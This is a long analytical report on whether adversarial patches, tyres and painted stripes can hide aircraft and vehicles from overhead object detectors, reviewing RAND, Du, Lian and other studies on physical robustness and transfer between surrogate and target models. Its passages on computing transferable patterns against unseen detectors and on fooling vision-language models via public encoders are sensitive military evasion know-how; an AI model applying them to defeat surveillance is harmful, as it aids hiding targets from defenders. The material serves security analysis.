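
Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team, disagreed with part of this. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and expect them in other models too. His objection is important for an airfield because the owner of aircraft D was lucky once and cannot count on the same shadow tomorrow. An optimised pattern is attractive because it is designed to work repeatedly.

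Zhang and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 paper when they say that many proposed attacks have questionable relevance to the real world. The paper supports them on which method an attacker would choose, but its main target was research on tiny, often invisible changes, unlike the garish squares in the aircraft studies. Gilmer and colleagues also thought models were easier to fool than the defence papers assumed. When they drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits, they typically needed only six tries to fool a model with the best defence of the time. The experiment gives no reason to trust the detector, although an aircraft's owner could not tell which tries had worked, because a secure server never shows them the model's answer.

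### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite pictures showed objects on top of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, and sharper pictures showed they were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on their upper surfaces, in some cases along the wings.

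The War Zone inferred that the tyres were probably there to break up the bombers' infrared outline so that a missile could not match it to a stored image. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile flies to a set location, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches the image. The War Zone noted that crude drones had attacked the base repeatedly without any tyres appearing, but described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown.

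Others interpret the same pictures differently. In the CNN report *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, Cotovio and Mezzofiore could not verify the purpose of the tyres, but experts told them the tyres might add a layer of protection against drones or make the aircraft harder to see. A drone manufacturer quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* thought the tyres might reduce the heat signature, but that infrared cameras would still show the bombers.

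A year later, in September 2024, Schuyler Moore spoke about computer vision at the think tank CSIS. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Her "classic unclassified example" was a plane seen from above with tyres on its wings. She said "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024, transcript).

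The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as official confirmation of Russia's motive, but she did not mention Russia in that passage, say why anyone had laid tyres on an aircraft, or give any test results. She was also talking about models that sift through large amounts of imagery, whereas the outlet's theory was about missiles. Tyres might fool a missile that compares a scene with one stored image but not a detector trained on thousands of aircraft, or the reverse.

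Moore's remark is still the closest thing to official support for the idea that a crude covering can hide an aircraft from a detector, but her point, like RAND's, was about speed. She said that if a command waits six months for a model that can recognise aircraft covered in tyres, the enemy will cover them with something else. She wanted soldiers to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves, and Central Command was about to test five companies' products for that purpose.

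In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck more than 40 aircraft at four Russian air bases, by Ukraine's count. The Insider describes the aircraft as protected by little more than the tyres on their fuselages. The attack doesn't show that tyres fail against AI, because people were steering the drones over mobile phone networks, and a pilot watching a video feed can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* considers it likely that AI helped with aiming, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes.

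The War Zone reports that Russia has since started building shelters for the bombers at Engels. This fits the view that ordinary cover is more useful than confusing a model. But a shelter may also stop a drone, so the construction does not show what Russia thinks of the tyres as camouflage.

### Striped trucks

In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported on pictures of Russian military trucks with bold zebra stripes. Ukraine was then using drones to hit supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of these drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which software may have flagged, and then dives at it.

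Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said stripes might help because a model learns to connect a label such as "truck" with the colours, textures and patterns in its training pictures. If those pictures contain only green trucks, the model has less to recognise in a striped one. He said armies also have a reason to keep such models narrow, because a model trained on military buses should not mark school buses.

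Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described the striped trucks as "out of distribution", meaning unlike the model's training data. He expected any one design to work only briefly. People can still easily recognize the trucks, and the model's owner can retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. But the Russians can then change the paint, and a truck with black and white swirls had already appeared.

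His estimate is worse for the defender than RAND's claim that retraining is often trivial, because thousands of photographs of a new paint scheme do not exist in its first week. The defender could perhaps shorten the wait by using software to add stripes to old photographs, as the patch researchers do with their squares.

Neither expert reported a test. The pictures show that someone painted the trucks, and the explanation of how the paint might work is plausible. But nobody has published how often a drone's software misses a striped truck compared with a green one, or an aircraft with tyres laid on it compared with one without. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told the broadcaster only that Russia keeps trying new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting to it.

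### Optimised patterns and unfamiliar paint

An adversarial patch and painted stripes may both lower a detector's score, but only the patch has to be calculated against a particular model. Stripes, or tyres placed on the aircraft, make it look unlike the training pictures, and that alone may lower the score.

The patch studies used random patterns as controls, and those results give a rough measure of how much an unusual appearance alone affects a detector. In Guo's test, small random squares hid hardly any extra aircraft from YOLOv5u, but the larger noise patch in the TNO study cut the detector's AP by almost half. Tyres along a bomber's wings or stripes over a whole truck can change far more of the surface than that patch did, so it is reasonable to expect a larger effect. Its size can't be predicted from these results, because tyres are not random noise and they leave the bomber's shape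 visible.

This difference partly supports RAND. If simple coverings work even moderately well, few armies will bother to build a surrogate model, compute a pattern and worry about how it prints. But this gives the detector's owner little reason to relax, because simple coverings are easier to use and so more opponents can try them, including those with no machine-learning staff.

A secure server does not stop ordinary camouflage, because tyres and paint require no copy of the model's weights and no queries to it. When they make the model miss an aircraft, that is an evasion attack, as it is with an optimised patch. RAND's case is strongest against optimised patches, but aircraft could still be hidden by other means.

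Ordinary camouflage also covers two situations that should be treated separately. A hangar roof hides an aircraft from everyone, so an army that employed only human analysts would have the same problem. Stripes and tyres hide it only from software, if they hide it at all. Despite the tyres on the bombers at Engels, human analysts identified two types and counted the aircraft.

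## Whether the pattern survives distance, angle and weather

When a pattern is printed and laid on an apron, the printing, the air, the camera's lens and sensor, and the image-processing software each change how it appears. In the studies that hid the most aircraft, researchers skipped most of these steps by editing their patterns into finished photographs. An American team and an Australian team have printed patterns and filmed them outdoors from above, but reached opposite conclusions.

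### From the apron to the image

Printing already changes some of the colours. Sunlight and shade then shift them again, and glare can wash out part of the pattern.

Haze lowers contrast because it blocks some of the light from the ground and adds scattered sunlight. Suppose two neighbouring squares have brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the haze lets 60% of their light through and adds 0.3. The sensor receives 0.42 and 0.78, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise.

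Satellites often view a target at an angle. From 30 degrees off the vertical, a flat square appears 13% shorter in one direction, and from 45 degrees it appears 29% shorter. On a curved fuselage, part of the pattern may be out of sight.

The lens then blurs the picture slightly, so each spot of colour spreads into its neighbours, and the sensor averages the light across the area each pixel covers. If that area is half black and half white, the pixel comes out grey, and no later processing can recover the squares. Many satellites also record colour in less detail than brightness, and software combines the two afterwards.

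Finally, the satellite or the supplier may compress the image. JPEG, a common format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine variation in each block less precisely than the broad variation. A small pattern may cover only two or three blocks in each direction.

The smoothness and printability penalties in the patch objective and the random changes the software simulates allow for some of this. But the changes Lian and colleagues list do not include haze or compression.

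### How many pixels the pattern gets

A square pattern a tenth as wide as the aircraft, like the small patch in the TNO study, would be 3.5 metres wide on an aircraft 35 metres across. Its width in pixels is 3.5 metres divided by the ground sample distance, which is the width on the ground that one image pixel covers.

| Ground sample distance | Width of the aircraft | Width of the pattern | Pixels in the whole pattern |
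|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 117 pixels | 12 pixels | about 136 |
| 50 cm | 70 pixels | 7 pixels | 49 |
| 3 m | 12 pixels | 1 pixel | about 1 |

At a resolution of 3 metres per pixel, the sensor blends the whole pattern into about one pixel, so how the pattern was computed makes no difference. But the aircraft is only 12 pixels wide, so the detector also has little detail to recognise it by.

Twelve pixels could be enough for a pattern to work. The digital studies shrink each pattern to fit the aircraft in the photograph, so their results already allow for the small number of pixels. On an aircraft 100 pixels wide, TNO's small patch would have been 10 pixels wide, and that patch lowered average precision (AP) by 56 points more than noise did. However, those studies don't account for how the air and the lens would affect the pattern. A pasted pattern keeps its contrast and crisp edges, while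 the aircraft around it was photographed through both.

### The Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues use the RAND drone test in their policy report, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical detail. A drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team fixed printed patterns up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. Bright sun caused glare, and dust and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

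The three detectors in the policy report were versions of Faster R-CNN. The team trained one on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, one on aerial images with 15-centimetre pixels, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. Before going to the desert, they edited patterns into images from the same three collections. These are the mean average precision (mAP) scores for the larger patterns:

| Detector trained on | No pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
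|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Aerial images | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71% | 71% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues' summary, that digital attacks cut detection rates to nearly zero on all three models, is too strong. The satellite model scored only 5% before the attacks, so its score had little room to fall. The Humvee model's mAP collapsed, but its average recall fell only from 77% to 73%, so it still put a box on the Humvee about as often as before. It also drew many false boxes, which ruined its precision.

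The false boxes resulted from the team's method, an attack by Mark Lee and Zico Kolter that increases the detector's total error, whatever form the error takes. In these tests, the attack mostly made the detector mark nonexistent objects inside the pattern, and in some images also kept it from detecting real ones nearby. Hartnett and colleagues point out that fixing such a pattern to a vehicle makes little sense as a way to hide it, because the false boxes land on the vehicle. They did it anyway to film the pattern against many backgrounds.

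The two publications describe the outdoor results differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patterns stopped the models from locating the Jeep correctly until the drone was above about 100 feet. In their example, the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patterns worked as intended. Both accounts can be true, because the team did not intend to split the box. A split box would not help hide an aircraft on an airfield, because the analyst would receive two alerts about it.

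The team then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets produced false boxes, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A pattern edited into the desert footage also worked, so they ruled out the scenery and suspected scale.

A pattern 160 pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels covers 48 metres of ground, but the team printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide, about one-fortieth of that width. In one digital test, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The team computed one pattern while randomly resizing it between half and double size, but it did no better outdoors. They did not use the random rotations and brightness changes that Lee and Kolter's method allows, and they acknowledge that these might have helped.

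Zhang and colleagues at RAND also write that an enemy would plausibly need patterns at least the size of a football field. They show no calculation, but an American football field is almost exactly 48 metres wide, the width at which a pattern would reproduce on the ground what the team had computed on the screen. Other patterns could be smaller, and one computed to fit a tenth of an aircraft's width would be 3.5 metres wide.

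Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even far greater resources would not produce a pattern that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from YOLOv3. They filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One type of pattern was a sheet on the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long.

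The test conditions strongly favored the attacker, because the researchers had the detector's weights and computed each pattern on hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it. They then printed the patterns, put them on or around three cars and filmed again.

They measured the attack's success by dividing the car's average object score with the pattern present by its average score without the pattern. The table gives this ratio, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

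| Place and car | Roof, in sun | Roof, in shade | Roof, moving | Around the car, in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 25% | 26% | 34% | 43% |
| Street, white | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% |
| Car park, grey | 51% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white | 75% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Suppose a car normally scores 0.90 and the confidence threshold is 0.50. If 25% of the score remains, the car scores 0.23 and disappears. At 51% it scores 0.46 and still disappears, but it would reappear if the threshold were 0.40. At 75% it scores 0.68, and the analyst sees it as usual. The percentages are averages over a whole video, and the score varies from frame to frame.

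The study has no printed random pattern as a control, which makes some of these figures hard to interpret. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only in the edited images, where those on car roofs left 71% of the score in the street and 49% in the car park. The printed roof patterns lowered the score far more than that in the street. But on the grey and white cars in the car park, the printed patterns did no better than the random ones in the edited images, so the effect there may come merely from covering the roof.

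The grey and white cars were tested in both places, and the roof pattern worked much less well on both from 60 metres than from 40. Distance may be the reason, but the camera and the pattern also differed. In the street, sun and shade made little difference to the grey car's score, but the white car's score fell further in the shade.

### A second paper with the same outdoor data

Woo and Lee (2026) appear to confirm these results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They report that strips around the car worked best in edited images, reducing scores by 85.51%, and that roof patterns worked best outdoors. They also conclude that training with simulated weather did not help.

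However, Woo and Lee's outdoor results repeat those of Du and colleagues. The caption of the results table cites the earlier paper, and all 11 values in the table are identical to those in that paper. The video frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, equal the sums of the frames that Du's team filmed with and without patterns. The two papers therefore count as one outdoor experiment, even though Woo and Lee write of vehicles "under our control".

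Du and colleagues had already found that the strips did better in edited images and worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the strips in an edited image are always in exactly the right position relative to the car. On a real street, small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb that arrangement, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, but the outdoor evidence for it comes from two cars.

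The digital results are their own, and they report two measures:

| Pattern in edited street images | Score reduction | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| Roof, random | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof, computed | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof, computed with simulated weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Around the car, random | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Around the car, computed | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Around the car, computed with simulated weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |

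The strips beat the roof patterns on score reduction, and training with simulated weather makes the attack weaker. Both results reverse when measured by mAP. The measures can disagree because score reduction counts every drop, even for a car whose score was already too low for any operator to see it, while mAP depends on whether real cars still rank above false alarms. The computed patterns differ by only a few points of mAP, so placement and weather training probably made little difference to how many cars the detector could find in edited images.

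The random roof pattern made a much larger difference, cutting mAP from 56% to 20%. Optimising the pattern took off another 14 points, so most of the drop came from covering the roof at all.

To simulate weather, Woo and Lee inserted the pattern and then brightened or darkened the whole image, added snow, rain or fog, shifted some colours towards autumn, or left it unchanged. These effects only crudely imitate real weather. They cut the detector's mAP from 56% to 34% on images without any pattern, but lowered the roof pattern's score reduction only from 73% to 64%.

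Smoothness mattered more than weather training. Without the smoothness penalty, the strips reduced scores by only 33%, compared with about 80% with a moderate penalty and 47% with the heaviest. A likely reason is that the software shrinks each image before detection, which averages away fine detail much as a satellite's sensor does. Printing cannot have caused the difference, because these were edited images.

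### Why the two outdoor tests disagree

The sheets in the two experiments were about the same width, and the one on the Jeep was larger in area, so print size cannot explain why the smaller one did better.

The number of pixels is harder to compare, because Hartnett and colleagues do not specify their drone's lens. The lens on the car park drone covered a strip of ground roughly as wide as the drone was high. If the desert drone had a similar lens, a 4-foot sheet would span about 19 pixels of a standard high-definition frame from 400 feet, and about 77 from 100 feet. Both figures exceed the 12 pixels in the satellite example, so a shortage of pixels probably does not explain the failure.

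A mismatch in size is a more convincing explanation for the 100-foot limit. The smaller of the RAND patterns was 160 pixels wide when the team computed it. With the assumed lens, the sheet would appear that wide from about 50 feet but only 80 pixels wide from 100 feet, and in the digital test, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth was enough to cancel its effect. So the limit may reflect the size for which the team designed the pattern. Du and colleagues scaled theirs during the computation to roughly the size it would have in the scene.

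The teams also prepared differently in other ways:

| | Jeep test | Car test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the pattern | Cause any error, mostly false boxes | Lower the object score |
| Images used to compute it | Public collections from other places | Photographs of the same street or car park |
| Random changes during computation | Size only, for one pattern | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise |
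| Detector's match with the scene | No class for a Jeep, and two of the three models not meant for deserts | Worked well on the cars before the attack |
| Measure of success | Whether boxes in the video frames changed as intended | Average fall in the score |

The last row makes the results look further apart than they are, because the two studies measured success differently. If the Jeep's score had dropped from 0.90 to 0.68, Hartnett and colleagues would have seen an unchanged box and recorded a failure. Du and colleagues would have recorded the same drop as a 25% reduction, as they did for the white car in the car park.

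Neither set of conditions matches the airfield. An aircraft's owner can photograph their own apron from above as often as they like, much as in the car test, but they do not have access to the detector on the secure server, whereas both teams had access to theirs. Satellite images vary less in scale than drone images, which helps the owner, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the owner cannot choose the angle of view or stop the operator from rescaling the image.

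### Tests with aircraft, and what is missing

*CBA* compared edited images with photographs of patterns printed on an office laser printer and placed on and around aircraft targets. Against YOLOv2, an earlier pattern placed on the aircraft lowered AP to 6% in edited images and 4% in the photographs, so printing did not weaken it. The version for the ground beside the aircraft lowered AP to 21% in edited images, but AP in the photographs was 77%, not far below the 86% without any pattern. Against Faster R-CNN, AP with the pattern beside the aircraft was 30% in edited images and 97% in the photographs.

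This fits the finding about strips around cars, but a digital test can also understate an attack instead of exaggerating it. *CBA*'s own background pattern left YOLOv3 with an AP of 75% in edited images but only 1% in the photographs.

None of the studies described here put a computed pattern on a full-size aircraft and photographed it from orbit or from a drone. The outdoor tests on cars used cameras no higher than about 120 metres, and the only test that lowered scores substantially went no higher than 60 metres. No satellite photographed any of the printed patterns, so no image of them was affected by the full depth of the atmosphere or by a satellite supplier's processing and compression. The weather in the digital tests was simulated, and no outdoor test measured how the effect changes as the view tilts away from the vertical.

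An army could run such a test on its own airfield with its own satellite, and would have good reason to keep the result secret. The lack of a published test is therefore poor evidence that the attack fails from orbit, though no published result shows that it works.

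## How much the attacker must know about the model

Both teams that filmed printed patterns outdoors from above had computed them on the same detectors they were trying to fool. An attacker facing a secure server has no copy of the detector and cannot submit test pictures to see how they score. The attacker can still compute a pattern on a surrogate model and hope it also fools the real one, so how much the secure server protects the detector depends on how often that works.

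### Why a pattern made for one model can fool another

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) notes that attackers may train the surrogate themselves. They then have its weights and can compute a pattern the same way they would with a stolen copy of the real model.

Whether the pattern transfers depends on what the two models have in common. Two detectors trained on similar pictures to tell aircraft from concrete are likely to learn some of the same features, such as where a wing meets the fuselage. A pattern that weakens one model's response to those features will probably weaken the other's. But the optimiser may instead exploit a quirk of the surrogate, in which case the pattern fails on any model without it.

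Lian and colleagues computed patterns against ten aerial detectors, and these patterns fit this explanation. The patterns for the four larger sizes of YOLOv5 look alike, while those for YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the Swin Transformer look quite different from one another.

Many detectors also use the same backbone, the network that turns pixels into features before the rest of the detector draws boxes. *FFA* (2024) describes an attack that targets the backbone, on the reasoning that disrupting it should also disrupt any detector built on it.

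### RAND's test with five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much each piece of secret information is worth. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square and showing one object from ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of the images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method:

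attacked image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

For every pixel, the gradient shows whether a higher or lower value would increase the model's error. The method changes each pixel's value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that would increase the error. If ε is 8 and a pixel's value is 120, the new value is 128 or 112.

In the white-box case, the RAND team took the gradient from the target model. In the other four cases, they took it from a surrogate built with varying amounts of information about the target model.

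| What the attacker knows | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | 65 points | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

Keeping everything secret reduced the 65-point loss in accuracy by only 10 points. Even the least informed attacker left the classifier not much better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten equally common classes. When the team heavily blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, the target's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

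Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise the US Department of Defense to prioritize protecting model weights and training data. Their results support this only weakly. Knowing the architecture alone helped the attacker about as much as having the training data alone. In a note in their report, they concede that such details gave only a minor advantage and advise the department to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its benefits.

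### Why a small classifier is weak evidence about aerial detectors

As the RAND team suggest, the attacker's surrogate model may have been unusually similar to the target, because CIFAR-10 is a very uniform collection and two models trained on it tend to turn out alike. An army's pictures of airfields could differ from an attacker's in sensor, season, angle and the types of aircraft shown, and blurring imitates only one such difference.

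It is also unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the architecture was. The main text lists 64 hidden layers for the target and 32 for the surrogate, but a note describes a simple three-layer network. If 64 and 32 are the widths of the layers, the two networks had similar architectures.

The attack was easier than hiding an aircraft. It changed every pixel of the image file, while a pattern on an apron changes only a small area. It also had to make only one label per image wrong, whereas hiding an aircraft means lowering the scores of several overlapping boxes. The report gives no result for random noise of the same strength, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the fragility of a small model that already misclassified about a quarter of the images. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the department repeat the test on the models it uses.

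### Transfer between aerial detectors

Lian and colleagues tested each of their patterns on all ten detectors, which gives 90 cases where the surrogate and the target differ. The table shows AP for six of the targets with the pattern on the aircraft, again with the clean output counted as 100%. The last two columns summarise the results for patterns from the nine other detectors.

| Target | Random noise | Pattern computed on the target | Patterns from other detectors, average | Patterns from other detectors, range |
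|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 26% | 9–66% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 59% | 72% | 65–89% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 74% | 81% | 75–92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 33% | 47% | 30–69% |
| SSD | 76% | 25% | 38% | 29–48% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 74% | 83% | 79–86% |

Against the first five targets, a pattern made using another detector kept on average 64% to 78% of the effect of one made with full knowledge of the target, after subtracting the effect of noise. Against the Swin Transformer, it kept about 41% and lowered AP by only six points more than noise did.

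The choice of target model mattered more than how much the attacker knew about it. An attacker with full knowledge of YOLOv5x got it down to 74%, while one without such knowledge of YOLOv2 got it down to 26%. The paper's summary gives a black-box drop of up to 85.48 points, which is the single best case and came from using a YOLOv5x pattern on YOLOv2.

Patterns optimised on a surrogate model sometimes did more damage than those optimised on the target itself. Patterns from the Swin Transformer and SSD lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 30% and 31%, while the pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 33%. The optimiser does not always find the best pattern, so the result with full knowledge of the model is not a strict upper limit on the damage.

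Patterns beside the aircraft transferred better to the Swin Transformer. Its AP was 58% with the pattern made for it and averaged 63% with patterns made for other models. However, Lian and colleagues did not run a control with noise in that position, and in *CBA*, patterns beside the aircraft lost most of their effect when printed.

The main limit of these figures is that all ten detectors were trained on the same public collection, DOTA, so the attacker had the defender's training data and lacked only the detector's design. The seven aerial detectors in *FFA* also shared their training data, as well as a backbone called ResNet-50. The attack in *FFA* edits the pixels of the objects in the image file. Averaged over all seven detectors, mAP was 82% on clean images, 12% when the attacker used the target detector to make the edits, and 39% when they used one of the other six. Using a different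 detector therefore reduced the damage by more than a third, even with the same data and backbone. An army that trains on its own labelled pictures, with a backbone it does not disclose, should lose less accuracy than these detectors did, but none of these studies measured how much less.

Many papers on overhead images do not test whether their attacks transfer to other models. In *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, Dai et al. (2024) cut the mAP of a YOLOv4 aerial-image detector from 89.52% to 0.8% by changing each pixel value by at most six units. They had the model's weights and left transfer for later work, so their result is little evidence of how well the attack would work against a detector on a secure server.

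### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer detectors often use transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, while older convolutional detectors build up from small neighbourhoods. Recent results conflict on whether attacks designed for one type also work on the other.

*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns on pedestrians seen by fixed cameras. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases. Patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded in only 4 to 30% of cases against Faster R-CNN and 16 to 62% against D-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Patterns computed on D-DETR succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, so an attacker who does not know the target's design would do better to compute the pattern on a transformer.

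Lian's aerial results suggest the opposite. The Swin Transformer's patterns were among the least effective against YOLO models and the most effective against Faster R-CNN. This may be because Swin is a transformer backbone that can feed various kinds of detector, while designs such as D-DETR also use transformers to produce the boxes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, whereas *AdvSerial* did not find strong transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different methods, and both tested pedestrians, so neither establishes what would happen with aircraft seen from above.

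*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) compared six models that take two overhead images of the same place and mark what has changed, including convolutional networks, transformers and a newer type called state-space models. Small changes to the image file did severe damage when the attacker had the model's weights, but were considerably less effective when made for one model and used directly on another. This is the most encouraging recent result for the owner of a secure server, although these models label areas of land rather than draw boxes around aircraft.

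Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, may give less protection. Such a model typically joins a ready-made image encoder to a language model, and some of these encoders are public. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adjust a picture, within a small limit per pixel, until public encoders compute similar features for it and for a chosen picture of a different scene. A vision-language model that the attackers have never had access to then tends to describe the other scene when shown the altered picture. Fu and colleagues report success against both general-purpose models and one built for overhead images.

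An army that used a vision-language model to double-check its detector could therefore be adding a component that an attacker can study on their own computers. But the attack needs fine changes across the whole image, so the attacker must be able to alter the image feed, and painting the apron would not be enough.

### How easily an attacker can get a surrogate

The materials for training a detector on photographs are public. Lian and colleagues trained their ten detectors with open-source code and public images, on consumer graphics cards. Guo and colleagues took their aircraft images from DIOR, another public collection, and used two widely available software frameworks. MAR20, a collection of military airfield images used in other attack studies, labels aircraft by type.

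An off-the-shelf general-purpose detector would be a poorer choice. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested five detectors that accept any object name as a prompt, all trained only on ground-level images. An attacker would probably have to retrain such a model on overhead images before its weaknesses resembled those of a military detector.

Radar surrogates are harder to build. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues found few public radar images that showed objects within a larger scene, since the best-known collection consists of vehicles already cropped and centred. A detector such as SATIM's is even harder for an outsider to reproduce because it is trained on radar images that the company's customers do not share.

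Keeping the architecture secret may give less protection than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers tend to settle on the same methods for a given task, so an enemy who learns that an army uses image recognition can guess the type of network. The attacker must still guess the details, and each wrong guess weakens the attack. The best surrogate would be a copy of the same commercial software leaked from another customer.

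### Working without feedback

The attacker also cannot query a model on a secure server to check the result, which rules out the query-based attacks described in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025). One such attack, in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), adjusts a pattern's position, texture and size according to the target model's scores, using up to a fixed number of queries.

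An attacker can test a pattern on several surrogate models, but the results may mislead them about the target model. In Lian's study, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 cut that model's average precision to 6%, so an attacker might have expected it to hide the aircraft from other models too. The same pattern left Faster R-CNN at 69% and the Swin Transformer at 86%.

The attacker can reduce this risk by computing the pattern against several surrogates at once and minimising the average loss, as Fu and colleagues do with their encoders. Suppose one pattern lowers an aircraft's score to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90 on three surrogates, and another lowers it to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The averages are 0.37 and 0.35, so minimising the average selects the second pattern. With a threshold of 0.50, the second pattern hides the aircraft from all three models, while the first hides it from only two. The second is more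 likely to work against an unknown fourth model, but the attacker still doesn't know how likely, because that model may resemble none of the three.

If the owner guesses wrong about the model and the detector still reports the aircraft, the analyst can see from the conspicuous pattern that the owner tried to hide this aircraft in particular. The owner may never learn that the pattern failed and may put it on other aircraft.

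The aircraft's owner can sometimes get feedback without access to the server. If a company posts its aircraft counts online, as MizarVision did, the owner can compare the posted number with the real one, but cannot tell whether software or a person did the counting. An air strike on a disguised aircraft is even harder to interpret, because the enemy could have found the aircraft through a different sensor or an informant.

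An attacker who guesses right may not find out that the pattern worked. An untested pattern is much less useful to a planner who needs to rely on the aircraft staying hidden than a method they can test, such as a hangar roof.

### Keeping models in reserve

Zhang and colleagues also consider what to do if the weights leak. The defender could split the training data into several parts, train a separate model on each, and use one while keeping the others in reserve. If the defender has good reason to think that someone has stolen the model in use, a reserve model replaces it. An attack built on the stolen model then has to transfer to the new one, just as an attack built on a surrogate would.

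The RAND team tested this on CIFAR-10 with three models, each trained on a third of the data. These models were easier to fool than a single model trained on all of it. Under a black-box attack, they were right 10 to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for the single model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the idea generally does more harm than good unless theft is very likely.

The paper's figures suggest that switching to a reserve model would help little even after a theft. A single model whose weights had been stolen still scored 8%, so switching would gain two to four percentage points. To keep a reserve, the defender would have had to use a poorer model every day until the theft. The paper does not give the smaller models' accuracy on clean images, so it does not show how much accuracy the defender would lose.

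A defender could avoid splitting the data by training every reserve model on all of it and varying the design instead. Lian's results suggest that this would help much only if the reserve were harder to fool than the model it replaced, in which case the defender might as well have used it from the start. A pattern computed on YOLOv5l left that detector with an AP of 72%, and switching to the larger YOLOv5x would have raised AP only to 75%. A pattern computed on Faster R-CNN left that detector at 33%, and switching to the Swin Transformer would have raised AP to 80%. With a pattern computed on the Swin Transformer, switching to Faster R-CNN would have lowered AP from 74% to 30%.

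Zhang and colleagues also tested secretly scrambling the pixels on the server before the model sees them, in a way the attacker cannot easily copy. This made attacks much less effective regardless of how much the attacker knew about the model, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20%, because such networks depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The defender has to accept this lower accuracy even when no one is attacking.

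Scrambling at least works even if the defender has no warning of an attack. A reserve model helps only if the defender has a reason to switch to it. An attacker who builds a surrogate model from public images steals nothing, and so gives the defender no reason to switch.

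## Whether repeated images, other sensors and analysts expose the aircraft

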